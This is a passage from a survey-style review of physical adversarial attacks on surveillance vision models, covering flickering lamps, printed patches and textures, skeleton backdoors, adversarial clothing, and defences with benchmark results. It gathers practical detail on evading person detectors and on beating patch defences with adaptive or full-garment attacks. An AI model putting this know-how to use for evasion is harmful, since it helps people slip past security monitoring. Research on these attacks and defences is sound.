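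D₁, called thickness, is the average squared size of the shifts. D₂, called roughness, adds up the squared change from one frame to the next and the squared change in that change, so it discourages rapid flicker and sudden spikes. For example, the repeating sequences +2, −2, +2, −2 and +2, +2, −2, −2 have the same thickness, but the second has less than a third of the roughness penalty. In a juggling clip that was hard to attack, penalising only roughness produced shifts 2.5 times as large as penalising only thickness did. Pony and colleagues still judged the smoother version less noticeable.

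### Where the 93% comes from

Pony and colleagues achieved a 93% fooling ratio against I3D in a digital test. They computed one universal flicker, meant to work on any clip, and added it to 5,000 video files from Kinetics-400, a collection of clips showing 400 kinds of human action. They had removed clips that the model already misclassified. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues wrongly attribute the 93% to a flickering LED bulb and apply it to R3D and MC3 as well as I3D.

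The table gives the digital results for all four models, with each shift limited to 20% of the brightness range. The random column shows the most successful of three kinds of random flicker.

| Model | Flicker computed on this model | Flicker computed on another model | Random flicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 93.0% | Not tested | 48.0% |
| R3D | 90.3% | 70.4–74.6% | 57.6% |
| R(2+1)D | 79.0% | 55.8–58.5% | 42.0% |
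| MC3 | 77.1% | 59.2–60.7% | 47.1% |

Random flicker alone made the models misread roughly half of the clips, so these recognisers were fragile under changing light in general. An attacker without access to the target model could compute a flicker on another model, but this raised the share of misread clips by only about 12 to 17 percentage points over random flicker.

A universal flicker also has to change the brightness far more than one made for a known clip. When Pony and colleagues computed a separate flicker for each video, they fooled I3D every time with an average shift of about 1% of the brightness range. The universal flicker needed 15.5%.

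### The test with a real lamp

For the physical test, a person performed actions in a room while a computer controlled a colour-changing bulb and I3D analysed the camera's video. Pony and colleagues provide example videos and plot one case in detail, in which the model read "ironing" as "drawing" while the lamp flickered. They give no success rate. They also report no physical trial with random flicker, which matters because random flicker disrupted the model so much in the digital tests.

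In the first of two versions, they filmed the scene beforehand, computed a flicker for that recording and used it in a similar scene, with the person in a different position and different clothes. The second used a universal flicker and needed no earlier recording, but people in the room could see it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the shifts as practically unnoticed, a description that fits the attacks on single video files much better than the universal flicker.

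An attacker in the room does not know which frame the software will treat as the first in a clip, so the team shifted the flicker to random starting points during the search and repeated it in a loop. On video files, this lowered the success rate against I3D from 93.0% to 83.1%. The lower figure is the closer digital comparison for the lamp. The attack also takes effect gradually, because at 25 frames a second the lamp must run for 3.6 seconds to affect every frame that I3D reads.

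Varying the starting point does not solve the problem of differing frame rates. The search assigns one colour to each frame, so a camera recording half as many frames a second would catch only every other colour. Many surveillance systems also skip frames to save computing power. An attacker would need to know how often the model receives a frame and have a lamp that can change colour quickly enough. The team made its flicker smoother partly because the bulb took time to brighten and dim. It also had to correct for differences between the bulb's colours and the camera's.

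A street offers almost none of these conditions. Daylight would overpower a bulb, and at night the light comes from many sources that the attacker does not control. A shop is indoors, but its ceiling lights are usually bright and staff would notice them flickering. A prison cell is closer to the test room because it is small and often lit by one fitting, but the prisoner rarely controls that fitting. The likelier attacker in either building is an insider or somebody who has broken into a networked lighting system. That person could also turn off the lights, but flicker leaves the camera with a usable picture and the software with an ordinary-looking label, so an automatic check for a dark image would find nothing wrong. Pony and colleagues see the visible version as relevant mainly where no human watches, or where a viewer would not recognise flicker as an attack.

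An attack with a high fooling ratio may also have little effect on alarms. Pony and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. If a model labels "punching" as "kicking", the attack counts as a success, but a system that reacts to both would still raise an alarm. With only two labels, "violence" and "no violence", every error would change whether the system raises an alarm.

### Printed patches

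Du, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *A motional but temporally consistent physical video examples*, report a physical patch attack with 77.5% success against a real-time action recogniser. They tracked where the patch would appear as it moved through the video, and computed one patch that stayed the same in every frame. They describe their work as the first physical attack on action recognition, but the flickering lamp came two years earlier. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues knew of only the lamp attack.

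In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) printed a round texture, fixed it to flat surfaces on objects and filmed people handling the objects. As a control, they filmed matching actions with a plain white patch in the same place. Their main target, V-JEPA 2, is a recent video model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos.

A single texture has to work across many actions and camera movements, but a change that makes the correct label less likely in one clip can make it more likely in another. To deal with this, Xia and colleagues first searched for a texture that made the model's internal summaries of different clips resemble one another and differ from the summaries of the same clips without the texture. They then adjusted the texture to lower the probability of each correct label. In both stages, they simulated how the texture would move, shrink and disappear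 behind hands. This simulation mattered most: in digital tests on predicting a person's next action, the attack's average success rate on new clips was 41.1% with it and 6.6% when they computed the texture for a fixed spot in the picture.

The printed texture made V-JEPA 2 misclassify 28.2% of the actions it would otherwise have labelled correctly, and mispredict the next action in 32.1% of cases. Adding the texture to the same recordings digitally gave rates of 25.8% and 32.4%, so printing and filming it barely weakened the attack. In a separate digital test of action recognition, the texture succeeded in 34.7% of new clips, compared with 5.6% for a black patch. Against another model, VideoMAE, the rates were much closer, at 17.7% for the texture and 10.8% for the patch.

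These are the most informative physical figures for this task, with some reservations. The white-patch and textured videos were separate takes, so ordinary variation between takes may explain some of the changed labels. Xia and colleagues had full access to each model they attacked. The clips show hands and objects at close range, as in a kitchen. A camera high on a car park wall would record the same texture much smaller and less sharply, and strong blur weakened the texture in simulation.

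There is still little evidence on physical attacks against action recognition. Guesmi and colleagues cover 94 physical attacks on a dozen vision tasks, none of them action recognition.

### Edited skeletons and a bodily trigger

Attacks on skeleton data are more common, but nearly all of them are digital. The attacker moves the recorded joints slightly before the action recogniser receives them. In *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020), a recogniser labelled an altered "kicking" sequence as "drinking water", although the movement looked almost unchanged. *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (2021) confirmed in studies with human viewers that such changes can go unnoticed.

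Studies disagree on how well these attacks transfer between models. *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2019) reports that its altered skeletons transferred well, while the 2020 work found transfer somewhat limited. *TASAR* (2024), which compares ten attack methods on seven recognisers, describes the transfer of existing attacks as weak. Its broader comparison makes weak transfer the more credible finding.

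Even an attack that transferred well would be hard for a person to perform. In *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out that a person cannot place every joint exactly where a computer has calculated. The 2019 work claims that its attack could be launched in the real world, but it tested this with computer-generated video of the altered skeletons rather than by having people perform the movements.

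Zheng and colleagues avoided the need for precision by planting a backdoor, as others have done in re-identification with a bag as the trigger. They added a small share of altered sequences to the training data, each combining an action with an unusual movement such as bending sideways. In their example, the trained model labels "shoot with gun" as "salute" when the person bends sideways while shooting. The trigger works despite differences in how people move, and they report that the attack worked on depth-camera recordings of real people.

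### False alarms and missed anomalies

An attack on anomaly detection can aim to cause false alarms or to hide real events. The digital attack in *FrameShield* aims for both by editing videos to raise the anomaly scores of normal frames and lower those of abnormal ones.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems* (2022) simulated the effect of an attacker repeatedly disconnecting a wireless camera from its network. Without any computed pattern, the disconnections caused frequent false alarms or prevented the software from detecting anomalies. Because this attack interferes with the video connection, the results provide no evidence about clothing, patches or lamps.

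Conspicuous physical attacks may work poorly against anomaly detectors. One detector in the 2022 tests predicts each coming frame and treats a large prediction error as a sign of an anomaly. A sudden colour flicker is hard to predict, so a lamp that hid an assault from an action recogniser could set off an anomaly detector on the same camera.

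## Which task is most exposed

Which surveillance task is most exposed depends on whether "exposed" means that researchers attack it often, that it is easy to defeat in physical tests, or that its failure does a lot of harm. Researchers have attacked person detection far more often than the other tasks. But one of the most complete failures in a physical test was in re-identification, where Su and colleagues found that a model never ranked the right person first once that person wore the team's camouflage clothes. Which failure does the most harm depends on what the system is for, since a missed detection can let an intruder through and a false match can direct suspicion at somebody who was never there.

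### How often researchers have attacked each task

The summary table in the 2023 survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists 25 computed attacks. Nine are on face recognition, and the other 16 divide as follows.

| Task | Attacks listed in 2023 | Physical attacks published later or missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Person detection | 12, three of them infrared | At least 12 from 2024 to 2026 |
| Re-identification | 1 | Camouflage clothes and a bag that triggers a backdoor (both 2024) |
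| Tracking | 2 | Projected light (2022) and the PapMOT patch (2025) |
| Action recognition | 1 | A moving patch (2022), a bodily trigger (2024) and a printed texture (2026) |

Detection made up 12 of the 16 (75%), and about 24 of 35 (69%) with the additions. The additions are not exhaustive, but there is no sign in them that the gap is closing quickly.

The 2026 survey by Dela Cruz and colleagues cites nine works on person detection, nine on thermal and infrared evasion, four on paired visible and infrared cameras, and eight on tracking. The tracking count overstates the research on physical attacks because it includes Tracklet-Switch and F&F Attack, which edit video files. The survey has no category for re-identification or action recognition.

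Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have thoroughly investigated only attacks on detection. They also conclude that physical attacks have proven effective against all surveillance models, whatever the task. They based that conclusion on one study each for re-identification and action recognition, and the action recognition study gave no success rate for its physical test.

### The argument for detection

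One can argue that detection is the most exposed task because physical attacks on it have been demonstrated most often, with high reported success, and because later tasks depend on its output. Huang and colleagues rely mainly on the dependence of later tasks. They call detection the foundational layer of surveillance and claim that pedestrian monitoring systems "universally" use it as their primary module.

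The number of demonstrations against each task partly reflects how easy they are to run. A basic trial against a detector needs a printed shirt, one camera and a free copy of the software. The first physical attack on re-identification needed footage of 30 people from three cameras before anyone put on a printed pattern. Published work also favours successes. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes physical tests against detectors that were not used to compute its patches, but omits the results because they were "not good enough to be reported". If other teams omitted similar results without saying so, the literature makes transfer between detectors look easier than it is.

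The volume of research on person detectors makes their weakness better established, but does not show that they are more vulnerable than systems for other tasks. When many teams using different cameras and garments all manage to hide people from detectors, the effect is unlikely to come from a mistake in one laboratory. A single study of another task does not provide that reassurance.

The high success rates were mostly measured on the detector used to compute the pattern, and they drop on other detectors. YOLOv12n, for instance, found at least 92% of people whichever older pattern they wore. Detector size also matters. The Adelaide team used edited images to test the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues, which was computed on YOLOv2. The smallest version of YOLOv5 had an average precision of 34.55 with this patch and 91.89 with a random one, a difference of 57 points. The largest version scored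 80.65 with the computed patch and 88.40 with the random one, a difference of 8 points.

This weakens the claim that detectors are easy to defeat, but it does not show that they are safer than other models. The teams that developed the adversarial poster, the flickering lamp and the printed re-identification pattern all had full access to the models they attacked. How well these attacks work on unfamiliar models in physical tests is mostly unknown, so attacks on detectors may seem to transfer worse only because researchers have measured how well they transfer.

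Later tasks depend only partly on detection. SiamRPN++, which tracks a target from a marked image, performed almost as well when the target wore clothing that defeated detectors, and many action recognisers take the whole clip without boxes. Where a tracker does need a detector, an attacker can defeat the tracker by making the detector fail for long enough or by corrupting the links between boxes. The tracker can bridge short gaps, but it has the detector's weakness as well as its own, so this dependence makes tracking more exposed than detection. It also means that one detection failure can disable several functions at once, which can increase the harm.

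### Why success rates do not give a ranking

Even for a single task, changing the confidence threshold can reverse which of two attacks has the higher success rate. Suppose a detector scores two people wearing different adversarial shirts in the same five frames. The wearer of shirt A scores 0.3 in three frames and 0.8 in the other two, while the wearer of shirt B scores 0.6 in all five. With a threshold of 0.5, shirt A hides its wearer in 60% of frames and shirt B in none. With a threshold of 0.7, shirt A still hides its wearer in 60% of frames, but shirt B does so in all of them.

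Wu and colleagues set YOLOv2's cutoff to zero on that detector's own scale and tuned the other detectors' cutoffs to best balance missed objects against false detections. This is a sensible way to run each detector near its best, but the success rates do not share one cutoff. Wu and colleagues also counted a box that covered less than half of the person as a "partial success". Huang and colleagues would count the same box as a miss because it would overlap too little with the true box.

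The choice of frames can affect the reported success rate as much as the threshold does. *DAP* reports a rate of 92.01% for its printed T-shirt. For each video frame, the testers noted whether the patch was visible and whether the detector found the person. *DAP* describes the rate as the share of missed detections that the patch caused. But the corresponding figures for an earlier naturalistic patch, 57.22% for success and 42.77% for failure, add up to almost 100%. This is consistent with a different measure, the share of frames with a visible patch in which the detector missed the person.

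Counting only the frames in which the print is visible would exclude the moments when the wearer had turned away. If the wearer is on camera for 100 frames and the print is visible in 60, the detector might miss the wearer in 54 of those 60 and find them in the other 46 frames. The attack then succeeds in 90% of the frames with a visible print, but in 54% of all frames. An operator who wants to know whether the camera would catch the wearer needs the second figure.

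Xu and colleagues used only frames in which the detector found a companion in ordinary clothes, and tests of action recognition usually leave out clips that the model already misclassifies. These are reasonable ways to isolate an attack's effect, but they also exclude some of the ordinary failures that a surveillance system would have.

The studies also differ in distance, viewing angle and participants. Huang and colleagues filmed a wearer from 5 to 30 m away, whereas the PapMOT patches worked only up to about 4 m. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested printed patches 24 cm wide and reported consistently high success from the front but only "acceptable" results at 30° to the side. Many physical trials involve three to five people, so one wearer's height or way of walking can affect the average.

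Success rates are also hard to compare across tasks because they measure different things. For detection, the rate is usually a share of frames, for re-identification a share of searches, for the adversarial poster a share of walks past a screen, and for action recognition a share of clips. Failure rates without a computed attack differ too. YOLOv5n missed nobody in ordinary clothes in the posture videos by Huang and colleagues. The model in the clothing test by Su and colleagues failed to rank the right person first in 15 to 30% of searches without an attack, and random flicker made I3D misread 48% of clips. A 50% success rate would therefore be a serious result for an attack on YOLOv5n, but it would not be evidence that computed flicker works better than random flicker.

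### Tests under controlled conditions

A fair comparison needs the same person, pose, light and distance for every pattern. The Adelaide team used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities instead of people, and a screen instead of printed patches so that they could change the pattern without moving anything else in the scene. They filmed from 2 to 9 m away, at up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above or below. As controls, they used a black screen and random noise. They also avoided the threshold problem by averaging the detector's highest score in each frame instead of counting misses.

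They used this set-up to test patches made of small, evenly coloured blocks, which should lose less detail than fine patterns when the camera is far away. These patches lowered the detector's scores more than the 2019 patch at most distances and angles. The effect generally weakened with distance, but the scores sometimes jumped sharply between neighbouring positions, even in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The team suspects that ambient light and losses in the camera's imaging process caused these jumps. If small changes in position matter this much, a success rate measured at one or two distances could be far from the average.

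The researchers then tried the patches on real people who turned, moved sideways and stretched out their arms. Both kinds of patch had some success but failed in most of these positions. The cardboard test is therefore useful for comparing patches, but it is a poor predictor of what happens when someone walks past a camera. The test also used a screen, which emits light and does not fold like cloth.

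PADetBench, a framework for simulated tests, varies the weather instead. Huang and colleagues used it to make 3,600 images for each of five AdvSerial patterns, with the camera looking down at 60° from 8 to 12 m away. The table shows the detector's miss rate for people without a pattern and its average miss rate across the five patterns.

| Weather | No pattern | Mean of five patterns | Difference |
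|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 5.6% | 36.8% | 31.3 points |
| Hard rain | 6.9% | 32.5% | 25.6 points |
| Rain with fog | 13.9% | 65.2% | 51.3 points |
| Fog | 26.4% | 67.5% | 41.1 points |
| Clear night | 30.6% | 70.2% | 39.6 points |

The patterns have the highest raw rate on a clear night. When the misses that occur without a pattern are subtracted, the patterns add most in rain with fog, and the clear night ranks third. The rates without a pattern all match a whole number of misses out of 72, so each may come from only 72 images, in which case one more miss would raise it by 1.4 points. Still, a detector that misses more than a quarter of people in fog or at night has a serious weakness even when nobody wears adversarial clothing.

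Older patches also lose much of their effect in some controlled tests. *DePatch* (2024) simulated physical changes one type at a time and found that the 2019 patch and AdvTexture were competitive with no changes applied, but that any single change made their performance drop sharply. The paper introduced a rival design, so its team had a reason to look for such weaknesses, but the finding fits the losses that other teams measured with real shirts.

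Dela Cruz and colleagues draw a similar lesson from REAP, a benchmark for adversarial patches, and from studies that vary the camera or cover a full range of distances. They argue that nobody should trust a robustness claim that hasn't been tested on several cameras. Their survey gives no success rates for these works, so it does not show how much changing the camera reduces an attack's success.

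The clearest negative result comes from overhead imagery. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) placed printed patches in desert scenes and tested detectors trained on aerial and satellite images. The physical attacks were "entirely ineffective". Objects seen from the air look very different from a pedestrian below a street camera, so the result does not predict how an adversarial shirt would perform. But it shows that success in close-up tests may not carry over to another viewpoint at all.

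All of these tests concern object or person detection. Without similar tests for re-identification, tracking and action recognition, nobody can say which of the four tasks is easiest to defeat under equal conditions.

### How often deployed systems fail without an attack

Laboratory tests also provide little information about the detectors that police forces and transport companies use. One official source on those detectors is the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), which evaluates France's trial of automated video analysis around the 2024 Olympic Games. The Paris police, the transport companies SNCF and RATP, and the city of Cannes took part. Most of the evaluation concerned software from one company, Wintics.

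The trial allowed the software to flag eight kinds of event in real time: abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the normal direction, entry into a restricted area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, overcrowding and fires. The law banned face recognition and other biometric processing, and the requirement to work in real time ruled out searching recordings for an offender.

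The Comité d'évaluation judged performance satisfactory overall for intrusion, direction of movement and crowd density. Results were uneven for abandoned objects and firearms, uncertain for crowd movements, and very unsatisfactory for fires and fallen people. Spotting an intrusion requires finding a person or vehicle in a given area, which is close to plain detection. A fall is the closest of the eight events to action recognition, although software might also recognise a fallen person from a single frame. So without any attack, the software was already less reliable on the event closest to action recognition than on the one closest to detection.

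Researchers cannot compare these judgements with an attack's success rate, because the judgements are not error rates. The committee reports that missed events were hard to measure. Software records what it flags, but somebody has to watch everything else to count its misses. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators. An operator may not notice if adversarial clothing increases the number of misses, because nobody knows how many there were before.

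The French Senate found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping or abandoning the system, citing the small number of products tested and the short periods of use. The National Assembly has since discussed running the trial at the 2030 Winter Games. That could provide better data if the organisers also recorded missed events. But the original trial did not cover re-identification, so it cannot show how the four surveillance tasks compare in ordinary use.

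### The four tasks side by side

The table compares what an attacker needs for each task and what happens if the attack works. The entries describe the best-documented physical attacks, and other attack designs might need more or less.

| Task | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control | Best physical evidence | How long the failure lasts | What recorded video can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
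| Person detection | A detector closely related to the target | Their own clothing | YOLOv5n missed the wearer in 392 of 525 images | Typically about half a second at a time in one simulation | The person's presence and actions, if the system was recording |
| Re-identification | For advPattern, the model and the view from each camera | Their own clothing | Tests of printed clothes with five people in one study and three in another | For every search that uses the affected images | The correct match, if someone compares the images or runs another model |
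| Tracking | The tracker or a closely related one | The background beside the target's path, or a board facing the camera | A poster on a screen captured the tracker's box in 57 of 80 runs | Until the tracker recovers or someone marks the target again | The path, unless the camera turned away |
| Action recognition | The model and, for the lamp, the timing of the frames | The lighting or the objects people handle | A printed texture changed 28.2% of correct labels at close range | While the light or texture affects the clip | The action |

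The strongest reason to call detection the most exposed task is that attacking it takes less preparation at the site. Somebody can prepare a garment at home and wear it past a camera they have never seen, although it may not fool the detector behind that camera. Attacks on the other tasks require steps such as taking photographs from each camera position, placing a poster beside the right path or controlling a lamp. Su and colleagues' clothes are a partial exception because they were designed without access to the re-identification model. This reason doesn't depend on how many studies exist or how their success rates compare.

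However, detection failures also tend to be short. A detector processes each frame separately, so it can find the wearer again as soon as an arm moves or the light changes. A tracker that has switched to the wrong person may keep following them, and a failed re-identification match affects every search that uses the same images.

Recorded video limits the harm of all four failures, because the person remains visible to human viewers and to other software. But Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that a detector may trigger the recording. If that detector misses the person, there may be no video to review. Missed detection is therefore much more harmful in these systems than in those that record all the time.

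### Intruders, searches, moving cameras and fights

A perimeter alarm depends on detection, and reviewing the video later cannot stop an intruder who is already inside. But a single detection may be enough to set off the alarm. YOLOv5n detected people sneaking past in AdvSerial clothing in about 8% of cases, the lowest rate for any movement in the test. At 25 frames a second, that rate averages two detections a second. The clothing would probably work much better against an alarm that requires several detections in a row than against one that reacts to the first, so the operator's choice of alarm rule can matter as much as the quality of the clothing.

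A cross-camera search usually gives the operator more time. If one image of the suspect finds nothing, the operator can try another or look for matches from a different camera. In advPattern's printed tests, the right person ranked first in about 26% of searches. If four searches had independent results, all four would fail about 30% of the time (0.74⁴). But the results depended heavily on where the wearer stood, so searches with similar images would tend to fail together. Impersonation is more harmful because the error could hurt the person who is imitated, especially if a guard acts on the match without comparing the images.

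When a motorised camera uses a tracker such as SiamRPN++ to follow a person someone has marked, clothing that defeats detectors should make little difference. A poster or projection along the route might still draw the tracker's box away, and the camera would then turn towards it and stop recording the person. Following a marked target is the only one of the four uses in which fooling the model can also remove the evidence from the video. In the closest test, the poster was less effective against a drone that followed people, partly because the drone's momentum often brought them back into view. A camera on a pole has no such momentum, so it might lose people more often, but the test did not include one.

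A fight detector is probably the least attractive target for a planned physical attack. People who start a fight in a station or a street rarely control the lighting or have a printed texture in the right place. The French trial did not include fights among its eight events, but its poor results for fallen people suggest that ordinary errors could be a larger problem than deliberate attacks. Adversarial clothing might matter if the software first detects each person and then analyses their movements. But if only one fighter wore it, the other could still trigger an alarm.

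## Defences and what they have been tested against

A defence may find the adversarial pattern in an image, restore the output that the pattern suppressed, or prove that no pattern up to a given size could have suppressed it. If someone wears an adversarial shirt, software that only finds the pattern will mark the print, but the person detector may still miss the wearer. Restoring the output means that the wearer is detected. A proof also covers patterns that nobody has computed yet, but holds only under stated conditions, such as a single patch of limited size.

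If a person reviews the alarms, a defence only has to signal that something is wrong, because an operator who reads "suspicious pattern, camera 3" can look at the picture and see the woman. That message is little use to a program that counts or follows people unattended, unless the defence also recovers her bounding box.

A defence that locates adversarial patches accurately does not always restore the detector's output well. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences and found that NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than the others. Yet fewer attacks succeeded against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. One likely reason is that covering part of a patch can be enough to disable it, while covering too much can also hide the person.

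### Finding the pattern and removing it

Ad-YOLO detects adversarial patches alongside ordinary objects. According to Nguyen and colleagues, its designers added an "adversarial patch" category to the last layer of YOLOv2 and trained the detector on a standard set of photographs with patches inserted. NAPGuard instead uses a separate model to draw a box around the patch, so that the system can remove that area before it looks for people.

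Segment and Complete (SAC) uses one network to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. The marked area often has a ragged outline, so a second step completes it into a whole shape, and the software removes everything inside. PAD needs no training on patches. It looks for areas that have little in common with their surroundings and that react differently to image compression, then uses a large general-purpose segmentation model to find their edges.

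LGS suppresses areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi looks for areas of high entropy (roughly, pixel values that are hard to predict) and fills them in. NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that do not resemble ordinary images.

### The 2025 benchmark

Zheng and colleagues tested these methods on 94,000 edited images containing 94 patches, which they computed with 13 attack methods on 11 detectors. The table gives the average precision for people, out of 100. The last column gives the worst result for any combination of detector and attack.

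| Defence | Mean average precision | Lowest average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | Not given |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |

The three best averages are almost equal, but NutNet has the best worst-case result. PAD took about 30 seconds per image. A camera recording 25 frames a second would capture another 750 frames in that time, so PAD could help with a later review of selected images but not with a live alarm.

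Zheng and colleagues also conclude that naturalistic patches are harder to defend against, because most defences improved detection only slightly. But these patches left less room for improvement, because they did much less damage in the first place. In one comparison, average precision without a defence was 73.5 for a naturalistic patch and 36.6 for T-SEA, a more conspicuous design. NAPGuard raised these figures to 81.3 and 79.2, so the defended detector still performed slightly better against the naturalistic patch.

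Defences that learn from examples depend heavily on which patches they were trained on. Retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on the team's new images raised average precision by 15.1 points on average. Two of the seven test patches were absent from the new training set. On one of these, by Wu and colleagues, SAC rose from 4.2 to 71.3, while Ad-YOLO rose only from 18.3 to 22.4. Excluding that SAC result, the average gain would be 12.5 points.

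In a physical test with 30 printed patches, photographed by phone from 3 to 9 m, LGS and NAPGuard were still effective. PAD did worse than many of the others because it often mistook people for patches and removed them. All the defences did worst when the patch was within about 30° of facing the camera directly. The test did not include clothing.

### Attacks computed with the defence in view

In the benchmark's main test, the attacker knew the detector but ignored the defence. An adaptive attack includes the defence in the search for a pattern. In the notation used earlier for computing a pattern, the attacker minimises

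E[ L_task( D( t( A(p, x) ) ) ) ] + L_phys(p)

where D is whatever the defence does to the image before detection. If the defence includes a separate patch finder, the attacker can add its score to the objective, so that the search favours patterns that fool the person detector and go unnoticed by the patch finder.

An attack can work far better when the attacker knows the defence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues made one set of clothes against an ordinary Faster R-CNN and another against a version trained to resist adversarial noise. The first set hid its wearers from the resistant version in 5.5% of images and the second in 76.6%. Testing only the first set would have made the defence seem much stronger than it was.

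Zheng and colleagues tested adaptive attacks separately. They bypassed SAC easily, and they bypassed LGS by making the patch smoother, since LGS relies on sharp differences between pixels. Jedi was harder to bypass, they reason, because the low-entropy patches that would escape it are also weaker.

PAD remained largely unaffected, reportedly because its segmentation model is so complex that the attacker has trouble working backwards through it. This makes an effective pattern hard to find but does not show that none exists. Attackers have got around similar obstacles before, including a camera's image-processing chip. The same caution applies to DIFFender, which relies partly on randomness.

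NAPGuard's measured performance depends heavily on the test. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that NAPGuard's designers did not evaluate it against adaptive attacks. In the benchmark's main test, Faster R-CNN with NAPGuard had a mean average precision of 85.8. When another team ran an adaptive test using the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues, the detector's mean average precision was 47.0 with NAPGuard and 37.3 without it.

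### Training the detector on attacked images

That adaptive test comes from Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*. Their defence uses adversarial training, which alternates between computing changes that make the detector fail and adjusting the detector so that it succeeds despite them. In symbols, it looks for the detector weights θ that minimise

E[ max L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

where the maximum is over all allowed changes δ to the image x, and y is the correct set of boxes. The method has no patch finder to evade. An adaptive attacker simply computes a pattern against the trained detector.

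PBCAT builds its training images in these steps:

1. For about half of the objects, the software places a square at a random position near the centre of the object's box. The side of the square is about 28% of the box's diagonal.
2. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones and measures how strongly a change in each would raise the detector's error.
3. It keeps the 32 most sensitive squares and changes their pixels by up to 64 levels on the scale from 0 to 255.
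4. It adds faint noise of up to 4 levels to the whole image.
5. It updates the detector and the changes from the same calculation, which keeps the cost close to that of ordinary training.

If the woman's box is 60 by 180 pixels, the retained squares cover about 1,440 pixels, or 13% of it. They cover the same area as the standard test patch, but they are separate and their positions vary. Random placement matters because a patch in a fixed position would show the detector where to draw the box.

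The faint noise in the fourth step contributes much of the protection. Training on whole square patches alone gave an average precision of 35.4 against the 2019 patch, slightly worse than no defence. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8, and selecting the sensitive squares raised it to 77.6. Larger training patches weakened the defence. In a version with 16 squares instead of 64, doubling the patch's side length cut average precision against AdvTexture, the repeating garment pattern from 2022, from 50.8 to 24.6. The team suspects that large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

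The next table shows results for Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues computed the attacks taking each defence into account. The two garment columns use simulated clothing, and the last column shows results for the 2023 camouflage by Hu, Chu and colleagues.

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | Ordinary simulated scenes | 2019 patch | AdvTexture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 86.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
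| LGS | 95.9 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 85.4 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 88.1 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 81.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Ad-YOLO | 90.0 | 90.2 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Training on faint noise only | 95.9 | 92.5 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 92.5 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lost less than one point on ordinary photographs and had the best result against all three attacks. Among the methods without adversarial training, Jedi did best against the patch, although the paper's text names SAC. The detector did worse with LGS than with no defence, so an attacker who knows about a defence may be able to exploit it.

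PBCAT's protection varies between detectors. On FCOS, a one-stage detector, it raised average precision from zero to 55.1 against AdvTexture, but only from 53.9 to 58.0 against the 2019 patch. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, average precision against AdvTexture reached only 16.8 with PBCAT. Li and colleagues did not test it on the YOLO detectors, which many of the attacks described earlier target.

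Li and colleagues argue that simulated tests are sufficient because printing and filming normally weaken an attack. This is reasonable for the attack, but a defence can also perform worse in front of a real camera, as PAD did. Their physical evidence consists of four videos of adversarial clothing from earlier teams. The detector trained with PBCAT found the wearers in most frames, but the clothing predates PBCAT, so it was not designed to fool that detector.

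### When the whole garment is the pattern

Methods that detect patches tend to be designed for a small patch with an edge, worn by an otherwise ordinary-looking person. A full adversarial garment leaves no ordinary clothing around it for comparison, and removing it from the image would also remove most of the person.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues first showed that a larger patch can defeat a defence. They tested FNC, which limits unusually strong responses inside the network and makes no assumption about patch size. With the standard patch, FNC kept average precision above 53, compared with 37.3 for the undefended detector. This advantage disappeared when they made the patch's sides 1.5 times as long and optimised it against FNC. The larger patch would cover about 30% of the woman's box, up from about 13%.

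They then designed one shirt and pair of trousers to fool three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: the ordinary detector, one with FNC and one trained on faint noise. Two men wore the clothes and turned in front of a camera 4 m away. The table shows how often each version missed them at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

| Defence | Wearers missed | Used to compute the clothes? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | Yes |
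| Training on faint noise | 64.8% | Yes |
| IDBD (entropy and gradients) | 69.5% | No |
| UDF (a trained frame around the image) | 81.3% | No |
| LGS | 82.8% | No |
| Jedi | 87.5% | No |
| APE (unusual features) | 94.5% | No |
| SAC | 96.1% | No |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | No |
| FNC | 98.4% | Yes |

With SAC or NAPGuard, the detector missed exactly as many wearers as it did undefended, and the same was true for three other sets of clothes. The most likely explanation is that the defences found no patch to remove. The attacker did not have to design the clothes to defeat either defence.

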